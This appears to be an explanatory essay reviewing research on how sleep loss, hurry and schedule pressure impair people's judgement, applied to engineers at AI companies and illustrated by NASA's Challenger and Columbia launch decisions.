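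The eight-hour group hardly got worse, while lapses in the six-hour and four-hour groups kept increasing for the full two weeks. By the end, the six-hour group lapsed about as often as people who had missed one night's sleep, and the four-hour group about as often as people who had missed two, according to Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* (2026). Soon sells scheduling software, but its summary is more precise than the experiment's own abstract, which combines the two groups and equates six hours or less of sleep a night with "up to 2 nights" awake.

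People judged their own decline badly. Three days without sleep raised sleepiness ratings by more than two points on a standard scale, but two weeks of short nights raised them by only about one. The four-hour group felt no sleepier than the six-hour group, although it did worse on the tests. So an engineer in the third week of a sprint may wrongly believe she is fit to check a test result. A company that relies on tired staff to report their own tiredness will probably miss much of it.

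Van Dongen's team found that lapses rose almost in proportion to the time people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day, added up over the experiment. For someone who is awake for *w* hours a day over *n* days, the excess is

*E* = *n*(*w* − 15.84).

Fourteen nights of six hours' sleep give 14 × (18 − 15.84), or about 30 hours awake beyond the daily threshold of 15.84 hours. Seven hours a night gives about 16, and eight hours gives about two. The formula doesn't include working time, so it predicts no difference between a 72-hour week and a 40-hour week if people sleep eight hours a night in both. But the subjects had no work to do, so the experiment couldn't have detected fatigue from work itself. The threshold is also an average, and people varied widely around it.

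Other experiments also found that short nights do harm, but their results differ on how the harm builds up. In *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003), Belenky and colleagues gave 66 volunteers three, five, seven or nine hours in bed a night for a week. The paper reports that people on five or seven hours slowed down and then seemed to level off, and that three nights of eight hours in bed did not bring them back to normal. One free Sunday may therefore not make up for six short nights.

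*Predicting vigilance vulnerability during 1 and 2 weeks of sleep restriction* compared people who slept five hours a night with people who slept six and a half. Lapses in attention increased at the same rate in both groups during the first week. In the second week, they kept increasing at that rate in the six-and-a-half-hour group but rose two and a half times as fast in the five-hour group. Calvin French-Owen slept at most six and a half hours on many nights of the seven-week Codex sprint, which is within the range where these experiments found harm.

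### Changing a plan after a night awake

Responding promptly to a signal has little in common with deciding what an odd test result means. *One night of sleep loss impairs innovative thinking and flexible decision making* (Harrison and Horne, 1999) used a more realistic task, a marketing game designed to train managers. Ten healthy, trained and highly motivated people played it during two 36-hour trials, one with a night's sleep and one without. In each session they reviewed the results of their last decisions and then made new ones. The market gradually filled up, so they had to find new ways to sell their product.

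*The Impact of Sleep Deprivation on Decision Making*, a review by Harrison and Horne (2000), describes an experiment in which people played a business game. After 32 to 36 hours without sleep, the players became insolvent or nearly so, and relied more and more on decisions that had worked earlier but no longer did. Yet sleep loss had no effect on their scores on a critical reasoning test that required them to absorb a lot of complex written material, so they could still understand the facts even though they couldn't use them to change course.

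Harrison and Horne argue in their review that tired people can often manage complicated tasks that are interesting and rule-based, because they make an extra effort. They do worse when they must deal with something unexpected or revise a plan. A tester who has been up all night might therefore complete a checklist well but fail to see that a strange result calls for tests that aren't on it.

The review also describes behaviour that would be a problem on a safety team. In a simulated military operation, soldiers who had worked for about 36 hours stopped updating their maps and put off tasks they had earlier done promptly. In experiments by Mark Blagrove, people who had missed sleep were less confident, more easily swayed by leading remarks and more likely to change their account of an event after criticism. If an exhausted engineer reports a worrying result and her manager suggests it is only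 a glitch, she may come to agree with him.

Ten players is a very small sample, although comparing each person with and without sleep makes it more informative. A later experiment supports the general finding. According to Washington State University's *Breakthrough study links sleep loss, decision disasters*, rested people noticed within 8 to 16 numbers that the correct response had changed, whereas people who had lost sleep struggled to use the feedback. Van Dongen told the university that sleep-deprived people "simply can't process feedback" from their actions and changing circumstances.

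That claim is too strong to apply to someone who has slept for six hours. Some evidence suggests that milder sleep loss has a similar effect. In a card-sorting study mentioned in Harrison and Horne's review, people who had lost only part of their sleep also stuck to strategies that had plainly stopped working. However, the collapse in the marketing game came after a whole night awake, which may happen before a launch but shouldn't in an ordinary 72-hour week.

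### Student programmers who stayed up

In *Need for Sleep*, Fucci, Scanniello and colleagues (2018) report what they call the first study of how sleep loss affects software developers. Forty-five computer science students in Italy had 90 minutes to write a program that turns English into Pig Latin, a word game. Twenty-three had volunteered to stay awake the night before, and the other 22 had slept. The researchers ran 13 hidden checks on each program.

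Programs by the students who had slept passed an average of 29 percent of the checks, or 3.7 of the 13, compared with 14 percent, or 1.9 checks, for those who had stayed up. The 14 percent figure excludes eight students whose reaction tests had not got consistently worse, which made the researchers doubt that they had stayed awake. Including them raises the figure only to 15 percent.

Fucci and colleagues fairly describe the result as a 50 percent fall in quality, but they overstate it when they write that the tired students' code was about 50 percent more likely to fall short of the specification. The share of failed checks rose from 71 to 86 percent, an increase of about a fifth.

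The tired students also did less work in the programming software and were less likely to write a test before the code it applied to, as they had learned to do. Neither difference remained significant once the researchers corrected for testing three hypotheses. The tired students spent more of their time fixing slips in the code, but the researchers decided to look for this only after seeing the data.

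The students chose their own group, so those who agreed to stay up may have differed from the others in ways that affected their programs. The groups had similar grades and earlier coursework, which makes a large difference in ability unlikely. The difference in sleep was also smaller than it sounds. Those who stayed up had been awake for 20.7 hours on average when the task began, whereas someone who got up at 7 the previous morning would have been awake for 26. The rested group had slept only six and a half hours. Comparing a full night's sleep with a night without any might have shown a larger difference between the groups' programs.

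The experiment is still a weak guide to AI companies. The students averaged half a year of professional experience, and experts may cope better with tiredness or know when to stop. Fucci and colleagues asked for replications with developers of different experience and with a working week of short nights, which would be much closer to a sprint. They also measured only whether a program met its specification, so the results don't show whether sleep loss makes engineers less likely to ask if the program should be released.

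### Noticing that a choice has a moral side

Barnes, Gunia and Wagner (2015), in *Sleep and moral awareness*, studied whether people notice that a situation raises a moral question, a step that comes before moral judgement. They randomly assigned 90 business students in Singapore either to sleep normally or to complete a short survey every hour from 11 p.m. to 8 a.m. The students who were assigned the surveys slept an average of 4.35 hours, and the others 6.43. The next day, all the students read about a clerk who says she shipped a medical clinic's late order two days ago, when it actually went out that morning. No patient was affected. The students then rated from 1 to 5 how far the situation raised ethical issues.

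The students who had slept normally gave an average rating of 4.11, and the tired students gave 3.73, which is 9 percent, or about 0.4 standard deviations, lower. This is a modest effect, and most of the tired students evidently still saw that the clerk's lie was an ethical matter. Their ratings varied more than the other group's, so a few of them may have missed the ethical issue while the rest noticed it as usual. When several people on a team check a result, that would be less dangerous than everyone's attention slipping at once.

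Barnes and colleagues also asked 127 Americans to record their sleep for four days and rate a different scenario each day. In the scenario closest to a skipped safety test, a manager skips the inspections of her company car because she can't be bothered, and a colleague who borrows it is hurt when the brakes fail. Participants slept a little over seven hours on average, so their short nights were much like those of someone with a demanding job.

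They were slightly more likely to see a moral issue after longer nights of sleep. The paper gives the effect as 0.12 but not its unit. If this means 0.12 points for each extra hour of sleep, a typical variation of 83 minutes would change a rating by about 0.17 points out of 5. If the figure is in standard deviations, the change is about 0.13 points. The effect is small either way, and something else, such as a stressful day, could have affected both sleep and attention.

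The third part of the research used web searches from 2008 to 2013. Americans sleep about 40 minutes less on the Sunday night after the clocks go forward. The next day, they searched less for 22 words related to morality than on the Mondays before and after, while searches in general did not fall significantly. This is weak evidence that sleep loss reduces moral attention, because nobody measured how long the searchers had slept, and "fair", one of the 22 words, could refer to a county fair.

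All three results were significant at the 5 percent level but none at the 1 percent level, so they need replication before anyone relies on them. Barnes and colleagues suggest that executives who work long hours may fail to see the moral side of deciding whether to cut corners or how to present poor results. That is plausible, but a difference of 0.4 points in students' ratings of a clerk is far from enough to show it.

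In *Unethical Decision Making and Sleep Restriction*, Dickinson and Masclet (2021) tested sleep loss more typical of working life. They randomly assigned more than 200 people to sleep either five to six or eight to nine hours a night for a week. Participants lived at home, continued their usual activities and wore devices that recorded their sleep. Those on short nights were more dishonest in a coin-flip task and a puzzle task, but were no more willing to pay to destroy another participant's money. The coin-flip task was optional, so its results may depend partly on who chose to do it.

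Within the ordinary range of sleep, tiredness seems to have little effect on which moral principles people apply. *Association of natural sleep with moral utilitarianism* reports six preregistered studies of 582 people in the United States, Britain and France, and finds only a weak link between sleep and utilitarian judgement, which puts the best overall outcome ahead of other moral rules. A tired engineer may therefore weigh a problem much as she would after a good night's sleep, and the greater danger is probably that she won't notice it.

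### Hurry without tiredness

Rested people can also fail to help someone in need if they are late. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some had to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, who stops to help an injured man after others have passed him. The experimenters told some students that they had a few minutes to spare, some that they were due at once, and some that they were already late. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

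Five of the eight students with time to spare (63 percent) offered some help, compared with ten of the 22 who were due at once (45 percent) and one of the ten who were late (10 percent). If two more of the late students had helped, their rate would have been 30 percent. Preparing to talk about the Good Samaritan made no significant difference, but 40 people are too few to rule out a useful effect.

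Darley and Batson thought that some of the hurried students had not seen the man's condition as calling for a decision. Others seemed to have noticed it and felt anxious, but went on because the experimenter was depending on them. In a 1978 follow-up, Batson and other colleagues found that hurry reduced helping mainly when students believed their appointment mattered to the research. That study also involved only 40 students, so the two experiments are suggestive at best.

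Both reactions could occur before a launch. An engineer with three days left might glance at an odd result without seeing it as a reason to stop. Or she might worry about it but carry on because 16 colleagues are waiting for her work. Better sleep wouldn't help much in the second case, while a later launch date might help in both.

The evidence that hurry also makes people dishonest has weakened. Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012), in *Honesty requires time (and lack of justifications)*, had people roll a die in private and report the number, which determined their pay. In two experiments, each with 72 participants, those who had to answer quickly cheated more than those with ample time. The result suggested that people's first impulse is to lie and that they need time to resist it.

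The effect of time pressure on cheating did not replicate in larger samples. Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020), in *Does Honesty Require Time?*, repeated the second experiment with 428 people and then, in smaller groups, with 297. The correlation between time pressure and cheating was 0.05 in the first replication and 0.03 in the second. They calculated that these results were about 16 and 10 times as likely, respectively, if hurry had no effect as if it had one. FORRT's *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the outcome as failed.

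A different task produced the opposite result. In *Time pressure and honesty in a deception game* (2019), an experiment with 1,389 people, participants were more honest when they had to hurry. In a deception game, one player sends the other a true or false message, so a lie can cost the recipient money.

Köbis and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, tried to explain such conflicts by combining 73 experiments with 12,711 participants. Each experiment pushed people to rely on intuition, for example by hurrying, tiring or distracting them. This raised the odds of lying by 46 percent when the lie harmed nobody in particular, such as when it used up a research budget. If 30 percent of people would normally lie, about 39 percent would when relying on intuition. The researchers found no clear effect when the victim was a specific person. Dickinson and Masclet's results fit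 this pattern, since their tired participants were more dishonest but no more willing to destroy another participant's money.

If the pattern is real, it is bad news for decisions about AI, because the people a model might harm are mostly strangers to those who release it. But only 14 of the 73 experiments used time pressure, and only 16 had a specific victim. The difference between the results for abstract and specific victims narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). Results also varied so much among the experiments with abstract victims that some would be expected to find less lying when people relied on intuition.

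The wider literature on dishonesty is shaky too. *The truth about lies* (2019), another meta-analysis, found substantial publication bias in almost all measures of dishonest behaviour, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. Journals have since retracted several papers in the field, and there have been allegations of data fraud. On present evidence, a deadline by itself doesn't reliably make people lie. It may still make them hurry past a problem, though the best-known evidence for this is a study of 40 seminary students.

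### Quiet mornings for a software team

The deadlines in these experiments lasted minutes or seconds, whereas a team at an AI company may be short of time for months. For *The Time Famine* (1999), Leslie Perlow, who studies organisations, spent nine months observing a 17-person software team at a large American company. The engineers needed to concentrate on their own work for long stretches, but colleagues and managers interrupted them all day, so they did much of that work early in the morning, late at night or at weekends.

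Perlow found that each crisis helped cause the next. Interruptions delayed planned work until it became urgent. Managers then asked for more progress reports and moved people onto the emergency, which delayed the next piece of work. The company rewarded engineers who visibly rescued the project, so people gained little by preventing crises or not interrupting colleagues. Although everyone worked long hours, they never had enough time for work that wasn't already late.

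Checking a model for unexpected dangers is the kind of planned work that such a team would put off, because no customer is waiting for it and nothing happens if it succeeds. Perlow's engineers worked long weeks and still lacked time for planned work, which supports the suspicion that extra hours fill up with urgent tasks rather than giving people more time to reconsider.

Perlow and the team then experimented with quiet time. At first, nobody was to interrupt a colleague before noon on three days a week, and later they tried other hours. Many of the engineers reported getting more done, and the team launched its product on time, which a senior manager attributed partly to the quiet hours. The experiment had no similar team without quiet time for comparison, and people who know they are part of an experiment may try harder.

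The improvement didn't last. After the experiment, the engineers went back to interrupting one another because the company still rewarded them for responding to crises. An AI lab that kept mornings free for examining odd test results would probably have the same problem unless it also promoted people for what they found, even when a finding delayed a launch.

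## Tired managers and launch dates at NASA

The people in these experiments knew that little depended on their answers. On 27 January 1986, NASA managers, some of whom had hardly slept, approved launching the space shuttle Challenger the next day in unusually cold weather. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the shuttle's loss to failed seals in one of its two booster rockets. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to hold in the hot gas. Gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, but every shuttle had returned safely. The commission also examined how managers had decided to launch, and its investigators asked some of them how much they had slept.

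### The decision of 27 January

NASA called off a launch at 12:36 p.m. that day because of crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Two hours after the postponement, engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah met to discuss the forecast. The temperature could fall to 18°F (−8°C) overnight, and no shuttle had flown with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C). At 5:45 p.m. Eastern time they raised the problem by telephone with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, and suggested waiting until at least noon. Judson Lovingood of Marshall took this as a recommendation to delay and thought the shuttle programme's senior managers should be told. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions, and he told the commission that the decision not to alert those managers was his.

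A second teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained that rubber hardens in the cold, so sealing a joint with it is like trying to plug a crack with a brick rather than a sponge. He said the first O-ring might seal too late, and by then the second might not seal at all. His main evidence came from a launch at 53°F in January 1985. He had found jet-black grease between the O-rings afterward, a sign that gas had got past the first. Someone objected that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had leaked much more, but he couldn't put a number on the effect of cold. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get the data they needed to do that.

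Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, objected that NASA had no minimum temperature for the joints and had flown 24 times without one. He argued that Thiokol was proposing a new rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might not be able to fly until April under that rule.

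At about 10:30 p.m. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately, and took thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that they weren't persuading the others. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed on two reasons to fly: the first O-ring could lose three times as much material as it had in the worst earlier case, and if it failed, the second would seal. Thiokol told NASA it now recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

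Lund later tried to explain to the commission why he had changed his mind. He said NASA had always made Thiokol prove that a booster was ready, but that evening the company had ended up trying to prove that it would fail. "I should have detected that, but I did not," he said.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing after the call. He understood that NASA had approved the booster only for temperatures down to 40°F (4°C). Mulloy had answered that the limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this reading was "asinine", because such a large mass of propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after several hours at 100 below zero. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. They told him that rough seas could delay the ships that recovered the boosters,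 but didn't mention the O-rings.

In the morning Rockwell, which had built the shuttle itself, told NASA that it couldn't assure a safe launch because of ice on the pad. Aldrich didn't take this as a refusal. Challenger took off at 11:38 a.m., when the temperature was 36°F (2°C), according to Hond's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025).

### What the commission found about sleep

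The commission's investigators reconstructed how participants at Marshall and at Kennedy Space Center, the launch site in Florida, had spent the five days before the accident. Because of the cancelled launch on the 27th, some key managers had slept very little the night before the teleconference, or had got up so early that they had been on duty for most of a day when it began. The commission did not mention sleep in its four findings on how the O-ring decision went wrong, but in its appendix on human factors it wrote that irregular hours and lack of sleep "may have contributed significantly to the atmosphere of the teleconference". It deliberately drew no specific conclusion about their effect on managers' judgement, and asked NASA to study the question.

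Later writers have been less careful. According to *On-orbit sleep problems of astronauts and countermeasures*, a research review, a report on the accident named lack of sleep as one of the important reasons for the managers' error. *The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers* lists the launch among catastrophes linked to sleep loss, but says only that tiredness "may have" led to poor judgement.

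HuffPost repeats a popular claim that certain managers had slept only two hours before arriving at work at 1 a.m. on the day of the launch. According to the commission's appendix, the short night was a day earlier. If the figure is right and only the date is wrong, those managers had been awake for more than 22 hours when the teleconference ended at about 11:15 p.m. That is slightly longer than the Italian students had stayed up before writing their programs, and long enough that the experiments in which sleep-deprived people stuck with failing plans are worth taking seriously.

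Some sleep scientists also suspected the time of day. A panel that reported in 1988 warned that people are especially prone to mistakes between 2 and 7 a.m. The Los Angeles Times' *Make the World Safer; Take a Nap* noted that last-minute decisions about Challenger had come before sunrise, though the panel found no cause-and-effect link between drowsiness and disasters. But the most important decision, Thiokol's reversal of its advice, came earlier, by 11 p.m. Eastern time (9 p.m. in Utah).

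The investigators interviewed people at Marshall and Kennedy about their sleep, but the four Thiokol managers who reversed the recommendation were in Utah, and it is unknown whether they were tired. Tired NASA managers may have pressed Thiokol harder than they otherwise would have, which would fit the commission's remark about atmosphere.

Fatigue might also explain why Mulloy didn't tell Aldrich about the argument over the O-rings. But about a month later, when he was presumably rested, Mulloy told the commission he still considered it a matter for his own level of management. This suggests that fatigue wasn't the reason, though he also had his conduct to defend.

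The evidence that fatigue caused harm is stronger for the ground crews at Kennedy. On 6 January 1986, three weeks before the accident, operators preparing another shuttle misread an error message and pressed "Continue" when they should have closed a valve by hand. They drained 18,000 pounds of liquid oxygen from the fuel tank without noticing. The loss chilled the engine inlet below its permitted temperature, which stopped the countdown 31 seconds before lift-off. The operators were eleven hours into their third consecutive 12-hour night shift. The contractor, Lockheed, named fatigue as one of the major causes, along with a badly designed display, poor training and too few staff.

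Many of their colleagues worked longer. Lockheed and Thiokol staff at Kennedy needed a director's approval to work more than 20 hours of overtime in a week, but timecards showed they exceeded that almost 3,000 times between October 1985 and early February 1986. One team leader worked 60, 96.5, 94 and 80.8 hours in four consecutive weeks.

A limit on consecutive days may have worked better. Thiokol required a vice president's approval for anyone to work more than 13 days in a row, and few of its people went beyond 12. Lockheed had no formal limit on runs of workdays that continued from one week into the next, and one of its electricians worked 50 days without a break. David Owen, a Lockheed manager, told investigators that most overtime was voluntary and that employees didn't want one colleague to get all of it. He and a NASA counterpart agreed that nobody monitored overtime for safety; the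 timecards were for accounting.

The commission concluded that work at the launch site played no part in the Challenger accident, so its most detailed evidence on long hours is about people who didn't cause it.

### Years of accepted damage

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist now at Columbia University, first thought that NASA's managers had knowingly broken the rules. She told Hond that they had looked to her like "amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind after going through the records, which included 160 of the commission's interviews and 122,000 pages of NASA documents, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

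In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argues that NASA had a clear procedure for deciding about risks and consistently followed it. Engineers couldn't observe the O-rings in flight, so they examined them afterwards, worked out what had gone wrong and tried to fix it. When the next shuttle returned safely, they took this as a sign that the fix had worked. They came to treat damage that had once alarmed them as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

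The commission's account partly matches Vaughan's. It wrote that NASA and Thiokol had failed to recognise the faulty joint, then failed to fix it, and "finally treated it as an acceptable flight risk". The two accounts differ mainly over blame. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of Marshall, the commission thought managers had known or should have known that the joints were hazardous, whereas Vaughan argues that they had sincerely come to believe the joints were safe enough.

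If Vaughan is right, the same managers might well have approved the launch after a full night's sleep. Some of the commission's evidence supports her. From July 1985, a formal NASA constraint should have prevented launches until someone dealt with the O-ring damage, but Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's. He is unlikely to have been exhausted every time. During the teleconference he relied on a justification for flying that NASA had written in 1982. Even Boisjoly had accepted some damage, and he explained in one of his charts that evening why Thiokol had continued to fly, but he objected to launching in colder weather than NASA had ever tried.

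But Boisjoly and Thompson had worked on the same joints and still opposed the launch, so accepting past damage didn't commit anyone to flying in the cold. Hardy had also said that he wouldn't launch if Thiokol objected. Vaughan's theory is therefore better at explaining why Marshall's managers wanted to launch than why Lund gave way during thirty minutes in Utah. He might have kept to his first recommendation if NASA had been less hostile to it, and tiredness could have affected how NASA reacted.

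The commission attributed Lund's reversal to commercial pressure, concluding that Thiokol's managers had changed their advice at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Mason said NASA's remarks had not made much difference to him and had probably affected the engineers more.

### What the formal reviews missed

NASA had procedures for catching a problem like this. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were fit to fly, and managers at successively higher levels reviewed the certificates. NASA held the final readiness review for Challenger on 15 January. NASA had classed the O-rings since 1982 as a part whose failure could kill the crew, but the commission found no mention of the O-ring problem in several inches of paperwork for the flight.

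Aldrich later learned that one reason for the gap was how Marshall defined an anomaly. Each project had to report anomalies to his office after a flight, but Marshall didn't count O-ring erosion as one, so it never reported the erosion to him. Aldrich, the launch director and the head of NASA's shuttle flights all told the commission that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director was sure he would have waited for 53°F if he had known, but he said this in hindsight, after seven people had died.

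Thiokol's engineers had put their objections on paper too, in the charts they sent to NASA before the second teleconference. At 5 a.m. on the day of the launch, William Lucas, the director of Marshall, asked about the concern from the previous evening. Mulloy and Reinartz told him that everyone had resolved it, and he saw Thiokol's fax recommending launch. Lucas knew that some people at Thiokol had first advised against launching, but he told the commission that the signed fax had reassured him.

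### Columbia and the February deadline

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. During its launch about 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The damage caused the shuttle to break apart as it returned to Earth, and again all seven people aboard died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the accident was a product of the shuttle programme's history and management rather than a random event.

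Foam had hit shuttles before. NASA was also trying to launch Node 2, a module for the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004. The board said this "artificial requirement" created intense schedule pressure. In a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2003), it wrote that the White House and Congress had in effect put NASA on probation. If the agency couldn't keep to its schedules and budget, it risked having to stop construction with the station much smaller than planned. Managers dismissed any suggestion that the date would be hard to meet.

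The World Socialist Web Site goes further, saying the pressure led managers to downgrade the importance of earlier foam strikes. It also says that when managers learned of the strike on Columbia, they worried about delays to future launches and not about the crew. The site is openly hostile to the Bush administration, so its claims about managers' motives call for more caution than the passage it quotes.

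Managers had more than two weeks to consider the foam while Columbia was in orbit, and their deadline was over a year away, so a sleepless night is unlikely to explain how they handled it. This suggests that a date can distort people's judgement even when they have time to think. In 1986, managers were exhausted and also faced a launch the next morning, so nobody can say what a rested group would have done in the same few hours.

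The effect of the deadline is harder to separate from that of habit. According to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, pressure to keep to the flight schedule had itself made managers increasingly willing to accept parts that didn't meet their specifications, because earlier flights had gone well. If so, postponing the Node 2 launch in January 2003 would have removed the immediate reason to hurry, but managers would still have been used to foam strikes. The board's agreement with Vaughan is not fully independent support for her theory, since, according to Hond, she was asked to sit on the board.

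In 2003, the board found that NASA's managers and engineers were overconfident and deferred to "layered and cumbersome regulations" at the expense of basic safety. It also found that an informal chain of command had grown up outside those regulations, and that people had stifled professional disagreement. The board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, unlike the one the Challenger commission had described.

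Managers may not have realised how much pressure their staff were under. According to Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, said that every manager denied there was any schedule pressure, while every worker reported a lot of it. Mason and Boisjoly had differed in much the same way about the 1986 teleconference. In both cases, an investigator who asked only managers would have concluded that the schedule mattered little.
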